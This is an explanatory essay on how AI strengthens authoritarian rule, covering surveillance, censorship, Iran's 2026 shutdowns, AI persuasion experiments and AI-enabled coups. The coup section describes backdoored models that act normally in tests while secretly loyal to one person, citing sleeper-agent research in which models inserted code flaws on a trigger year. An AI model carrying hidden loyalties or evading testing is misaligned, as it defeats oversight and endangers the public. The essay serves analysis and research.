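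*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines facial recognition purchases by Chinese police in the 2010s. It combines government contracts with news-based records of unrest, which covered 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Using the weather as an instrument for unrest gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

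To test whether the purchases worked, the study looked at weather that tends to bring unrest. Such weather caused less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result probably reflects policing rather than general modernisation. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer new officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

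The records of unrest come from news reports, which is a weakness because police who are better at preventing protests may also be better at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues warn that AI was not the main source of China's political stability. Their data also end before language models were widely used. Noam Yuchtman, one of the four researchers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that future work would have to show whether other kinds of AI strengthen autocracies outside China's local police.

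### Facial recognition at protests

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Police can use it live, to compare people walking past a camera with a watchlist, or afterwards, to search for a face from a photo or video. The second use matters more for a mass protest, because police can film the crowd and visit people at home the following week, without needing to stop anyone on the day.

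In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and detained him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and accepted that the police had probably used facial recognition. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. Police then used phone records and, according to some protesters, facial recognition to trace people who had been there. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, so the protesters may have got what they wanted even though the police could find them.

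Police in democracies use the same methods, sometimes for reasons few people would object to. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021 to stop Congress from confirming an election result, American police used facial recognition to help identify the attackers. London's police said in 2025 that live facial recognition had led to 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024, including those of suspects wanted for rape and robbery.

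The same cameras can scan people nobody suspects of anything. In 2018 police in Cardiff used live facial recognition near a protest against an arms fair. Ed Bridges, one of the protesters, took the force to court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled its use of the technology unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide where to use it and whom to put on a watchlist. Privacy International treats facial recognition at protests as an example of authoritarian use of technology. Its October 2026 report also examines Brazil, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and the United Kingdom.

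### Why most people on the list are innocent

A camera can record that someone went to a march, but the state has to infer from messages, contacts and movements whether that person helped to organise it. Because organisers are rare, the state will often be wrong when it identifies someone as one.

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 5,000 organisers, and software correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else.

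| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 499,950 | 49,495,050 | 49,995,000 |
| Total | 504,900 | 49,495,100 | 50,000,000 |

The software flags about 505,000 people, and only 1% of them are organisers. In general, the share of flagged people who are organisers is

*s × b / (s × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))*

where *b* is the share of organisers in the population, *s* is the *sensitivity* (the share of organisers whom the software flags) and *f* is the *specificity* (the share of other people whom it correctly leaves alone). When *b* is tiny, even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more names than the organisers do.

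A state that wants to identify the right people can reduce the number it wrongly flags. It can set a stricter threshold. If the software flagged only half of the organisers but wrongly flagged one other person in 10,000, the list would shrink to about 7,500 names, a third of them organisers. The state can also run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. If the second test were as accurate as the first and the two made unrelated mistakes, 9,900 people would remain, about half of them organisers. In practice, the tests often make the same mistakes. A journalist who interviews activists has contacts, messages and travel that all look suspicious for the same innocent reason.

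Otherwise officers have to investigate. At ten hours a person, checking all 505,000 people on the list would occupy about 2,800 officers for a year. AI can write the dossiers much faster, as the Chinese religious affairs office found, but a dossier based on the same misleading data will repeat the mistake. Officers can also approve what the software recommends without investigating. At 20 seconds a person, one officer could finish the list in under two years.

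Something like this may have happened in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Lavender, an Israeli military system, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an air strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently.

A state that mainly wants to frighten people has much less reason to worry about the error rate. In the example, becoming an organiser raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%, even though nearly everyone on the list is innocent. The mistakes may even help the state, because if one person in a hundred is on the list, most people will know somebody who is and can't be sure what that person did.

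China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang is an extreme example. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, phones and home visits, and treated behaviour such as unusual electricity use as suspicious. Leaked documents record that it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. The authorities were apparently willing to lock up thousands of harmless people to avoid missing a few they considered dangerous.

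Repression on this scale has drawbacks for the ruler, which is why Xu thinks stable dictatorships usually avoid it. It can lower productivity, bring foreign sanctions, provoke wider resistance and split the elite. It also teaches people to hide their opinions more carefully, which leaves the ruler less well informed. Fear stops deterring people if they expect the same treatment as organisers even when they stay quiet, because they then gain nothing by doing so. A ruler can reduce these drawbacks by singling out a minority, as China did, or by choosing milder punishments, since arresting half a million people could start a revolt but refusing them passports or promotions probably wouldn't.

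### Who sells surveillance and who buys it

Few governments build all of this themselves. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Repression at home had helped Chinese firms compete. *AI-tocracy*, by the same economists, found that a firm's first police contract in an area with recent unrest led it to produce about 49% more software within two years, much of it for ordinary commercial customers. The contract also tripled the firm's chance of starting to export.

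China's sales of surveillance AI were split about evenly between established democracies and other countries, while American firms sold mostly to established democracies. After accounting for how China sold other advanced technology, however, it was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair at the same time. The technology may not have caused this decline, because a ruler frightened by protests may both buy cameras and harass the opposition.

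The researchers found many of the sales in company announcements, so secret deals are missing. Some recorded sales have little to do with repression, such as the German firm Bosch's contract for security equipment on the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. Among the 100 largest economies, established democracies made an average of 18.2 purchases each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, partly because the established democracies are richer.

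Newer suppliers build on general-purpose AI. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The user was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The platform sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and youth, and estimated whether they supported or opposed the government. It also wrote briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. The project was still a pilot when Anthropic found it, and Anthropic saw no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

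### Surveillance in democracies

The systems that Sania and colleagues compared include the live facial recognition vans used by British police and Flock Safety's network of number plate cameras in the United States. Thousands of American police forces use Flock, and many let each other search their records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

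Sania and colleagues argue that a fragmented system can be as dangerous as a centralised one, because responsibility is spread over so many organisations that none has to answer for the result. A town council may approve Flock cameras to catch car thieves and never learn that an officer in another state has used them to look for a demonstrator.

The comparison also covers SlimmeCheck, a Dutch system meant to identify welfare applications in Amsterdam that needed closer review. The city tested it for bias, corrected it for flagging too many people with a migrant background, and tried it on real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women, so the city abandoned it. Amsterdam could make that decision because it wanted to treat applicants fairly and had measured how often the software was wrong. A security service that keeps its list secret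 may never find out how many people on it are innocent.

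## Censorship, shutdowns and AI persuasion

A security service that knows who the organisers are can punish them one by one. A government can also keep everyone else from hearing about them, by blocking information or flooding people with other material, or it can persuade people that the government is right. Iran took blocking to an extreme in 2026. AI could make a bigger difference to flooding and persuasion than to blocking, because both take a lot of writing.

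### What Chinese censors remove

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. They found that even vitriolic criticism of the state and its leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together in the streets.

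To measure this, the researchers looked at sudden bursts of posts about a topic and subtracted the share that censors removed at other times from the share they removed during the burst. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. During the collective-action events, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether the posts attacked or supported the state. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011, when posts about him and deletions both rose sharply.

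Deleting supportive posts makes sense if the government's main fear is coordination, because readers can still learn about a protest from a post that condemns it. A complaint about a corrupt mayor, however, gives the central government information that preference falsification would otherwise hide.

In 2014 the same three researchers tested the finding by submitting their own posts to 100 Chinese sites, and got the same pattern. But *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) points out that the government had invited public comments on some of the policies in the original data, so it had asked for much of the criticism that survived. After accounting for this, the paper finds that censors do target general criticism of the state. The original posts also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and censors have since become less tolerant. The safest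 conclusion is that calls to act together were the censors' first priority, and that criticism was never as safe as the 2013 paper suggests.

### Why small obstacles are often enough

Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding in her 2018 book *Censored*. Fear means threatening people with punishment. Friction means making information slower, more expensive or harder to reach, for example by removing a search result or blocking a site that people can still open through a VPN. Flooding means publishing so much other material that people miss the information or lose interest in it.

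Roberts argues that the Chinese government mostly reserves threats for journalists and activists. Threatening everyone would draw attention to the forbidden topic and cause resentment, whereas someone whose page fails to load may blame the connection and read something else. Determined people can get around such obstacles, but most people won't make the effort.

King, Pan and Roberts studied flooding using leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. In 2017 they estimated that Chinese officials and their helpers write about 448 million fake social media posts a year. They extrapolated this national total from the one district, so it could be far off. The people writing the posts seldom argued with critics and instead praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts at tense moments.

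AI removes much of the labour of producing propaganda. In 2023, DCWeekly, a website linked to Russian propaganda, started using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. Morgan Wack and colleagues found that the site then published more than twice as many articles, and that these were about as persuasive to readers in a survey experiment as the earlier ones.

If friction works because few people care enough to overcome it, removing it should change little. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They gave some students 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign websites. Nearly half of those students never activated it. The rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites, and their political views barely changed.

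Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news, using newsletters and small rewards for answering quizzes about the articles. These students kept reading after the four months of encouragement ended. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Reading uncensored news changed the students' views, but access alone was not enough. The students were an elite group, and the study measured their attitudes and plans rather than whether they protested.

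Friction can fail when a government applies it suddenly to something people already enjoy. In September 2014, China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts found that many users got VPNs to keep seeing their friends' pictures, then used the VPNs to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years.

### Filtering systems for export

A government can now buy a firewall instead of developing its own. In September 2025, news organisations and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to Fang Binxing, who led the development of the Great Firewall. The documents describe sales to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

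Geedge's main product is installed in internet providers' data centres, where all their customers' traffic passes through it. It can read unencrypted traffic. When traffic is encrypted, it uses metadata and traffic patterns to identify the app or VPN, and can then slow or block the connection. In Myanmar, where a junta has ruled since 2021, the company had equipment in 26 data centres and could monitor 81 million connections at once. One proposal in the files would give each internet user a reputation score and cut off those who scored too low, but there is no sign that any customer used it.

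In Pakistan, Geedge built on equipment that the Canadian company Sandvine had supplied. A supplier's files may exaggerate what its products can do, but they are good evidence of who bought them. The products also combine censorship with surveillance, because a machine that recognises a VPN to block it can also record who tried to use one.

### Censorship inside language models

More and more people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine, and the company behind the chatbot can decide what it will discuss. China's rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In a study published in early 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. The Chinese company DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese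 models' answers were also shorter and more often wrong. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The Chinese models may have learned from censored text, or their developers may have trained them afterwards to avoid certain topics. Pan and Xu think censored text is not a sufficient explanation, because the models' English answers were censored too, and the gap between Chinese and American models was wider than the gap between languages. All of these models are now old, and users can retrain any model they can download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer the forbidden questions.

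Governments can influence foreign models through their training data, without giving anyone an order. Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in language models' training data. They also found that commercial models gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese than in English. Companies also have their own interests. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

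When an AI model refuses to answer, the user can tell that the topic is sensitive. Users are less likely to notice when an answer leaves out a massacre or a strike, and getting that answer takes no extra effort that might make them suspicious. For a censor, omission is therefore a better form of friction than a blocked page.

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

Iran disconnected its people from the global internet twice in 2026, first during mass protests and then during a war. The protests started on 28 December 2025 over the economy. For the first eleven days, the authorities slowed or cut connections mainly around bazaars, universities and other protest sites. Phones often appeared to be online, but nothing loaded.

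On 8 January the protests grew sharply, and that evening the authorities cut off internet access. According to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), they also took down text messages, mobile and landline phones, and the National Information Network, the domestic system of Iranian websites and apps that the state had spent over a decade building. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) finds that international traffic took more than two hours to fall almost to zero. Text messages came back after about a week, then domestic apps, then Google Search. Most connections returned on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still only 59% of its earlier level.

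The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026) saw internet traffic drop to well under 1% of previous levels and stay there until 26 May. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, counted 2,093 hours offline, or just over 87 days. Ynet reports that this is the longest shutdown on record for any country except North Korea, which never really connected. The government called the shutdown a military necessity, and a state under attack has reasons to fear spying and cyberattacks. However, the shutdown continued for almost seven weeks after the ceasefire of 8 April.

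Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, worked out how the authorities cut off access. Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. During protests in 2019, Iranian networks withdrew many of these announcements, a change outsiders could easily see. In 2026 most of the announcements stayed in place, but the state company that runs Iran's main international gateway silently discarded the traffic. By controlling this one gateway, the company could disconnect dozens of providers almost simultaneously, then restore access for selected services and people without rebuilding anything.

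Senior officials never lost access because they have special SIM cards that connect to the global internet, and state media kept posting on Telegram and X. The government extended access to more groups under pressure from businesses and professionals. By May, phone companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual report on online freedom from the American organisation Freedom House. Selling access this way protects the ruling coalition from the harm the shutdown causes and gives everyone else a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities.

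Ordinary people could still communicate a little. In January, volunteers shared connections from smuggled Starlink satellite terminals with thousands of others, and hundreds of thousands used a messaging app that ran on servers inside Iran. Most VPNs failed, but some users shared settings for working connections in the comments on state-approved news sites. The authorities jammed Starlink's signals and hunted for terminals, and Vesteinsson reports that one man accused of having a terminal died after a violent arrest.

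#### What the shutdowns cost and achieved

Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated the direct cost at $30–40 million a day and thought that indirect losses were probably twice as much, as Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports. NetBlocks put the direct losses from the second shutdown at $3.287 billion, according to Independent Persian, which works out at about $37 million a day. Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, shows where such a figure can come from:

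*4% of GDP from the digital economy × $1,016 million of GDP a day ≈ $40.6 million a day*

This treats the whole digital economy as lost, although some of it kept running on the domestic network. It also leaves out the damage to everyone else, such as an exporter who can't email a customer. If Kolahi is right about indirect losses, the total was $90–120 million a day, roughly a tenth of Iran's output. War damage and a naval blockade were also hurting the economy, so nobody can measure the shutdown's share precisely.

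About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. In January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, warned that online businesses could survive for about 20 days without it (IntelliNews, *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*). The second shutdown lasted more than four times that long. In Tehran, a gigabyte of data at times cost $7.50, about a hundred times the usual price.

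The government crushed the January protests by killing thousands of people and detaining tens of thousands. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026), a report by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, gives 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February, with more than 11,730 cases still under investigation. No one can say how much the shutdown contributed, but it made the killings harder to document. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) notes that much of what happened did not reach the outside world at the time.

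Shutdowns can also backfire. When Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, protests in Cairo spread from one central square to many neighbourhoods. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went outside to find out what was happening. President Hosni Mubarak lost power two weeks later. In Iran, the security forces were willing to shoot protesters, which may have mattered more than whether people could communicate.

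Iran's internet did not return to normal when it reopened in May. Two days later, NetBlocks found that 86% of the earlier connections were back, but the network analysis firm Kentik found that traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) calls this a "hybrid" shutdown, in which the authorities restrict traffic while the gateways look open to automatic monitors. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that scans after the reopening showed 3.6 times as many devices as before the shutdowns, mostly because equipment at the gateway was sending false replies. In December, Novak's *Iran's Internet* (2026) still described rising prices, restricted access and a lucrative black market in VPNs, though it appeared on a website that supports the opposition.

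Access Now's *Rising And Resisting In The Darkness* (2026) counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number so far. Democracies impose them too, including India, which had 84 in 2024 by Access Now's count. Russia is preparing for longer shutdowns. Since September 2025 it has kept a list of approved services, including state media and the state messenger Max, that providers must keep online when they cut off the rest. According to Vesteinsson, some of these services failed anyway during shutdowns in May 2026. If Russia can make the list work, banks and taxi apps will keep running during shutdowns, which will make it easier for the government to cut people off.

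### How well AI changes minds

Two large studies from December 2025 measured how far a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political views. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science*, reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again.

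A conversation with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, shifted people's views by about 9 points compared with a control group. A 200-word message written by the same model shifted them by about 6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Improved in open models trained alike |
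| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 | Not reported |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2 points |
| Newer training by OpenAI for GPT-4o | 3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 13 points |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information quickly. With every technique combined, the estimated effect was 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, but 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to cause the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up made more of them but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arose because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

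Tailoring arguments to the individual made surprisingly little difference, so the dossiers that security services compile with AI may be much more useful for punishing people than for persuading them. Choosing among possible replies made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an opposition party or a cult could use this technique, not just a government.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied how conversations with AI models affected voters in real elections. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the typical effect of a television advertisement. The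 model supporting Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the study.

Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's character. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when supporting the right-wing candidate, despite instructions to be truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit such gaps in the information a model has learned.

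The two studies found much the same thing using different questions, countries and models, so the basic result is fairly secure. The British experiments included several of the most advanced models available in May 2025, and current models may well be more persuasive.

### Would it work as state propaganda?

The participants in both studies had agreed to take part and received payment for their time, and in the election experiments Nature Asia notes that they knew the model would try to persuade them. Citizens can close the window. A rough estimate of the average change in a population is

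*r × e × d*

where *r* is the share of people who have such a conversation, *e* is its immediate effect and *d* is the share of the effect that lasts. If 5% of adults talk politics with a government chatbot, it moves them 10 points and 40% of that lasts, average opinion shifts by 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues regard reaching people as probably the most important obstacle. Campaigns already know the problem. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contacting voters in general elections had an average effect of about zero on whom they chose.

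People may also trust a government chatbot less than one from a university. Many have heard official lies for years, and they can check claims about prices or queues against their own experience. Nazi radio worked best on listeners who already shared its prejudices, and it put some others off.

A state has advantages that the experimenters lacked. It can block foreign chatbots and make one assistant the normal way to book a doctor or do homework, which could raise *r* from 5% to 50% and the shift in the example from 0.2 points to 2. The assistant could also return to a subject for years, so the effect would have less time to fade. The state wouldn't have to tell users that the assistant was meant to persuade them. In a 2025 experiment, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans discuss policy questions with a chatbot without telling them that it might be biased. Democrats and Republicans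 both moved towards the chatbot's bias, even when it contradicted their party's views. The study was small and the conversations were short, and nobody has published a comparable test of a government-controlled assistant that people have used for years.

Propaganda can help a ruler even if nobody believes it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew the official slogans best were no more satisfied with the government than other students, but they thought it was better at keeping order and were less willing to join protests. Huang's explanation is that only a strong government can make everyone sit through so much propaganda. A survey cannot prove that the slogans caused the difference, but if he is right, a chatbot that praises the president to 50 million sceptical users could still discourage them from protesting.

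## Replacing the soldiers, officials and workers whom rulers depend on

A ruler who fails to silence or persuade his opponents can still use force, but other people have to carry out his orders. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, head of government. The elected ministers fled, and millions of people joined a general strike. Senior officials ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank refused him money. The rebel soldiers had obeyed him, but he couldn't govern without the officials and workers, and he gave up after four days.

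A refusal achieves much less when the ruler can easily replace whoever refuses. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the student protesters. The army removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led the troops in, and the soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

A ruler seldom knows in advance how many people will refuse. Suppose he needs ten army units to fire on a crowd, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But soldiers watch one another, so one unit's refusal can spread. Ten groups of armed drones running the same AI model would probably all act alike. If they do, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 90%. The ruler could also test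 the model in private beforehand, whereas sounding out ten commanders might give away the plan.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a very small group seize power without persuading many others to help. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think that even established democracies are at risk.

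On the first route, AI systems are openly loyal to one person. An army adopts autonomous weapons, perhaps in a hurry because a rival country is doing so, and the president insists that they put his orders above the law. He can then order them to surround parliament, which human soldiers might refuse to do. If civil servants and power workers go on strike, as they did against Kapp, other AI systems can do enough of their work to keep the electricity on, pay wages and keep the state running.

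The second route relies on hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company who has replaced most of his researchers with AI could tell that AI to make the next model secretly loyal to him. The new model would behave normally in tests and pass its loyalty on to the successor it helped build, until the army bought a system with the same loyalty. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed that part of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown that a model can pass a complicated political loyalty down through several generations without anyone noticing.

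The third route is exclusive access to the best AI system. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its competitors, and a few executives or officials could keep its best system to themselves on security grounds. They could use it to design weapons or hack the army's existing drones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so a few people have already had sole access to a politically important capability.

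Regime insiders account for most of the forced exits in Svolik's data, so AI would worsen an existing danger. But each of these routes requires several things to go right for the plotter, including AI far better than any that armies are known to use. The plotter also has to trust the AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the online forum LessWrong that if someone gives AI the means to seize power, few people are left to stop it from keeping that power for itself.

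Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most advanced ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company's model controls them all.

### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

People could also lose influence without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI to a country that lives off oil. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If most of its revenue comes from AI, that reason becomes weaker. Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring junior staff, then automate increasingly senior jobs.

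Suppose a government cares only about its budget and staying in power. It will pay for a public service if

*t × G + V > C*

where *G* is how much the service adds to economic output, *t* is the share of this that the government collects in tax, *V* is what public support is worth to the government and *C* is the cost. A $10 billion school programme that adds $50 billion to output at a tax rate of 30% brings in $15 billion, so even a ruler who cares nothing for public opinion would fund it. If AI does most of the work and educated people add only $10 billion, the programme brings in $3 billion. The government will then pay for it only if public support is worth at least another $7 billion.

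Where elections are fair, *V* can be very large, because a party that closes the schools will lose. A dictator has to worry about revolt instead, and surveillance and armed drones would reduce that threat. The intelligence curse is therefore most dangerous in a country where AI has replaced the police as well as the taxpayers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar process that nobody plans. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. An organisation may have a good reason each time it replaces a person with AI, such as keeping up with a competitor that has already done so. But wealth moves to the owners of AI, who can spend it on lobbying for laws that suit them and speed up the replacement. People might keep the right to vote while officials have less and less reason to care what voters want.

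Voters could in theory stop this by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money. Whether they could in practice depends on why governments gave them power. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after it had conscripted millions of them. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, so people can win rights by arguing and organising as well as by being useful in war.

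### What oil did to democracy

Oil is the closest historical test, because a government can earn a great deal from it while employing few of its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that their governments used the money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

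In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Oil countries may be less democratic for other reasons, such as weak institutions that existed before oil was found. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over time, some back to 1800, and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general it did not, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

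Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Using the same data, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. This makes sense, because rulers can spend only the money they receive. But researchers who choose where to divide the data after seeing earlier results are more likely to find an effect by chance.

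A different method also suggests that oil harms democracy. Kevin Tsui studied the size of oil discoveries, which depends less on government policy than oil exports do. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels left a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy three decades later. Iraq started with roughly that amount, but few countries have found nearly as much.

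The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one.

Some oil-rich rulers do provide for their people. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Its citizens got these benefits without gaining the right to choose their government. In the inequality above, *V* had risen because the king had more reason to fear a revolt. Elsewhere, oil money has gone missing. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that Brazilian towns with oil royalties reported spending much more on public services, but residents' living standards barely improved.

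The outcome could be better or worse with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and police, but AI may eventually replace many of them. However, AI's benefits could spread more widely than oil's if chips and electricity are not too scarce, because software is easy to copy and oil is found only in particular countries.

### The people machines still need

Even rulers who live on oil income depend on oil workers. In autumn 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which deprived the Shah of most of his income within weeks. An AI-run state would depend on technicians at data centres and power stations, and on chip factories that are often in other countries. Some of this work is hard to automate because it relies on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people never write down. Drago discusses this obstacle in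 the Future of Life Institute interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025).

A ruler's dependence on technicians protects the public only if the technicians side with the public. A ruler could pay 50,000 of them extremely well and watch them closely, much as dictators already do with elite troops. He would still need a ruling coalition, but a smaller one, and most people would have no job in it that they could refuse to do.

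Robots have not come close to replacing the police. In 2023 New York's police tested a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station. It couldn't use the stairs, and an officer had to accompany it. The city retired it after a few months. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, but an officer steered it by remote control.

Armies have adopted robots faster. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People operated these machines remotely, though, and policing a city involves different work from capturing a trench. Officers have to search flats, question witnesses and tell a protester from someone on the way to work. Drones could disperse or kill a crowd long before robots could do all of this, so a ruler might need far fewer riot police but still need many ordinary officers.

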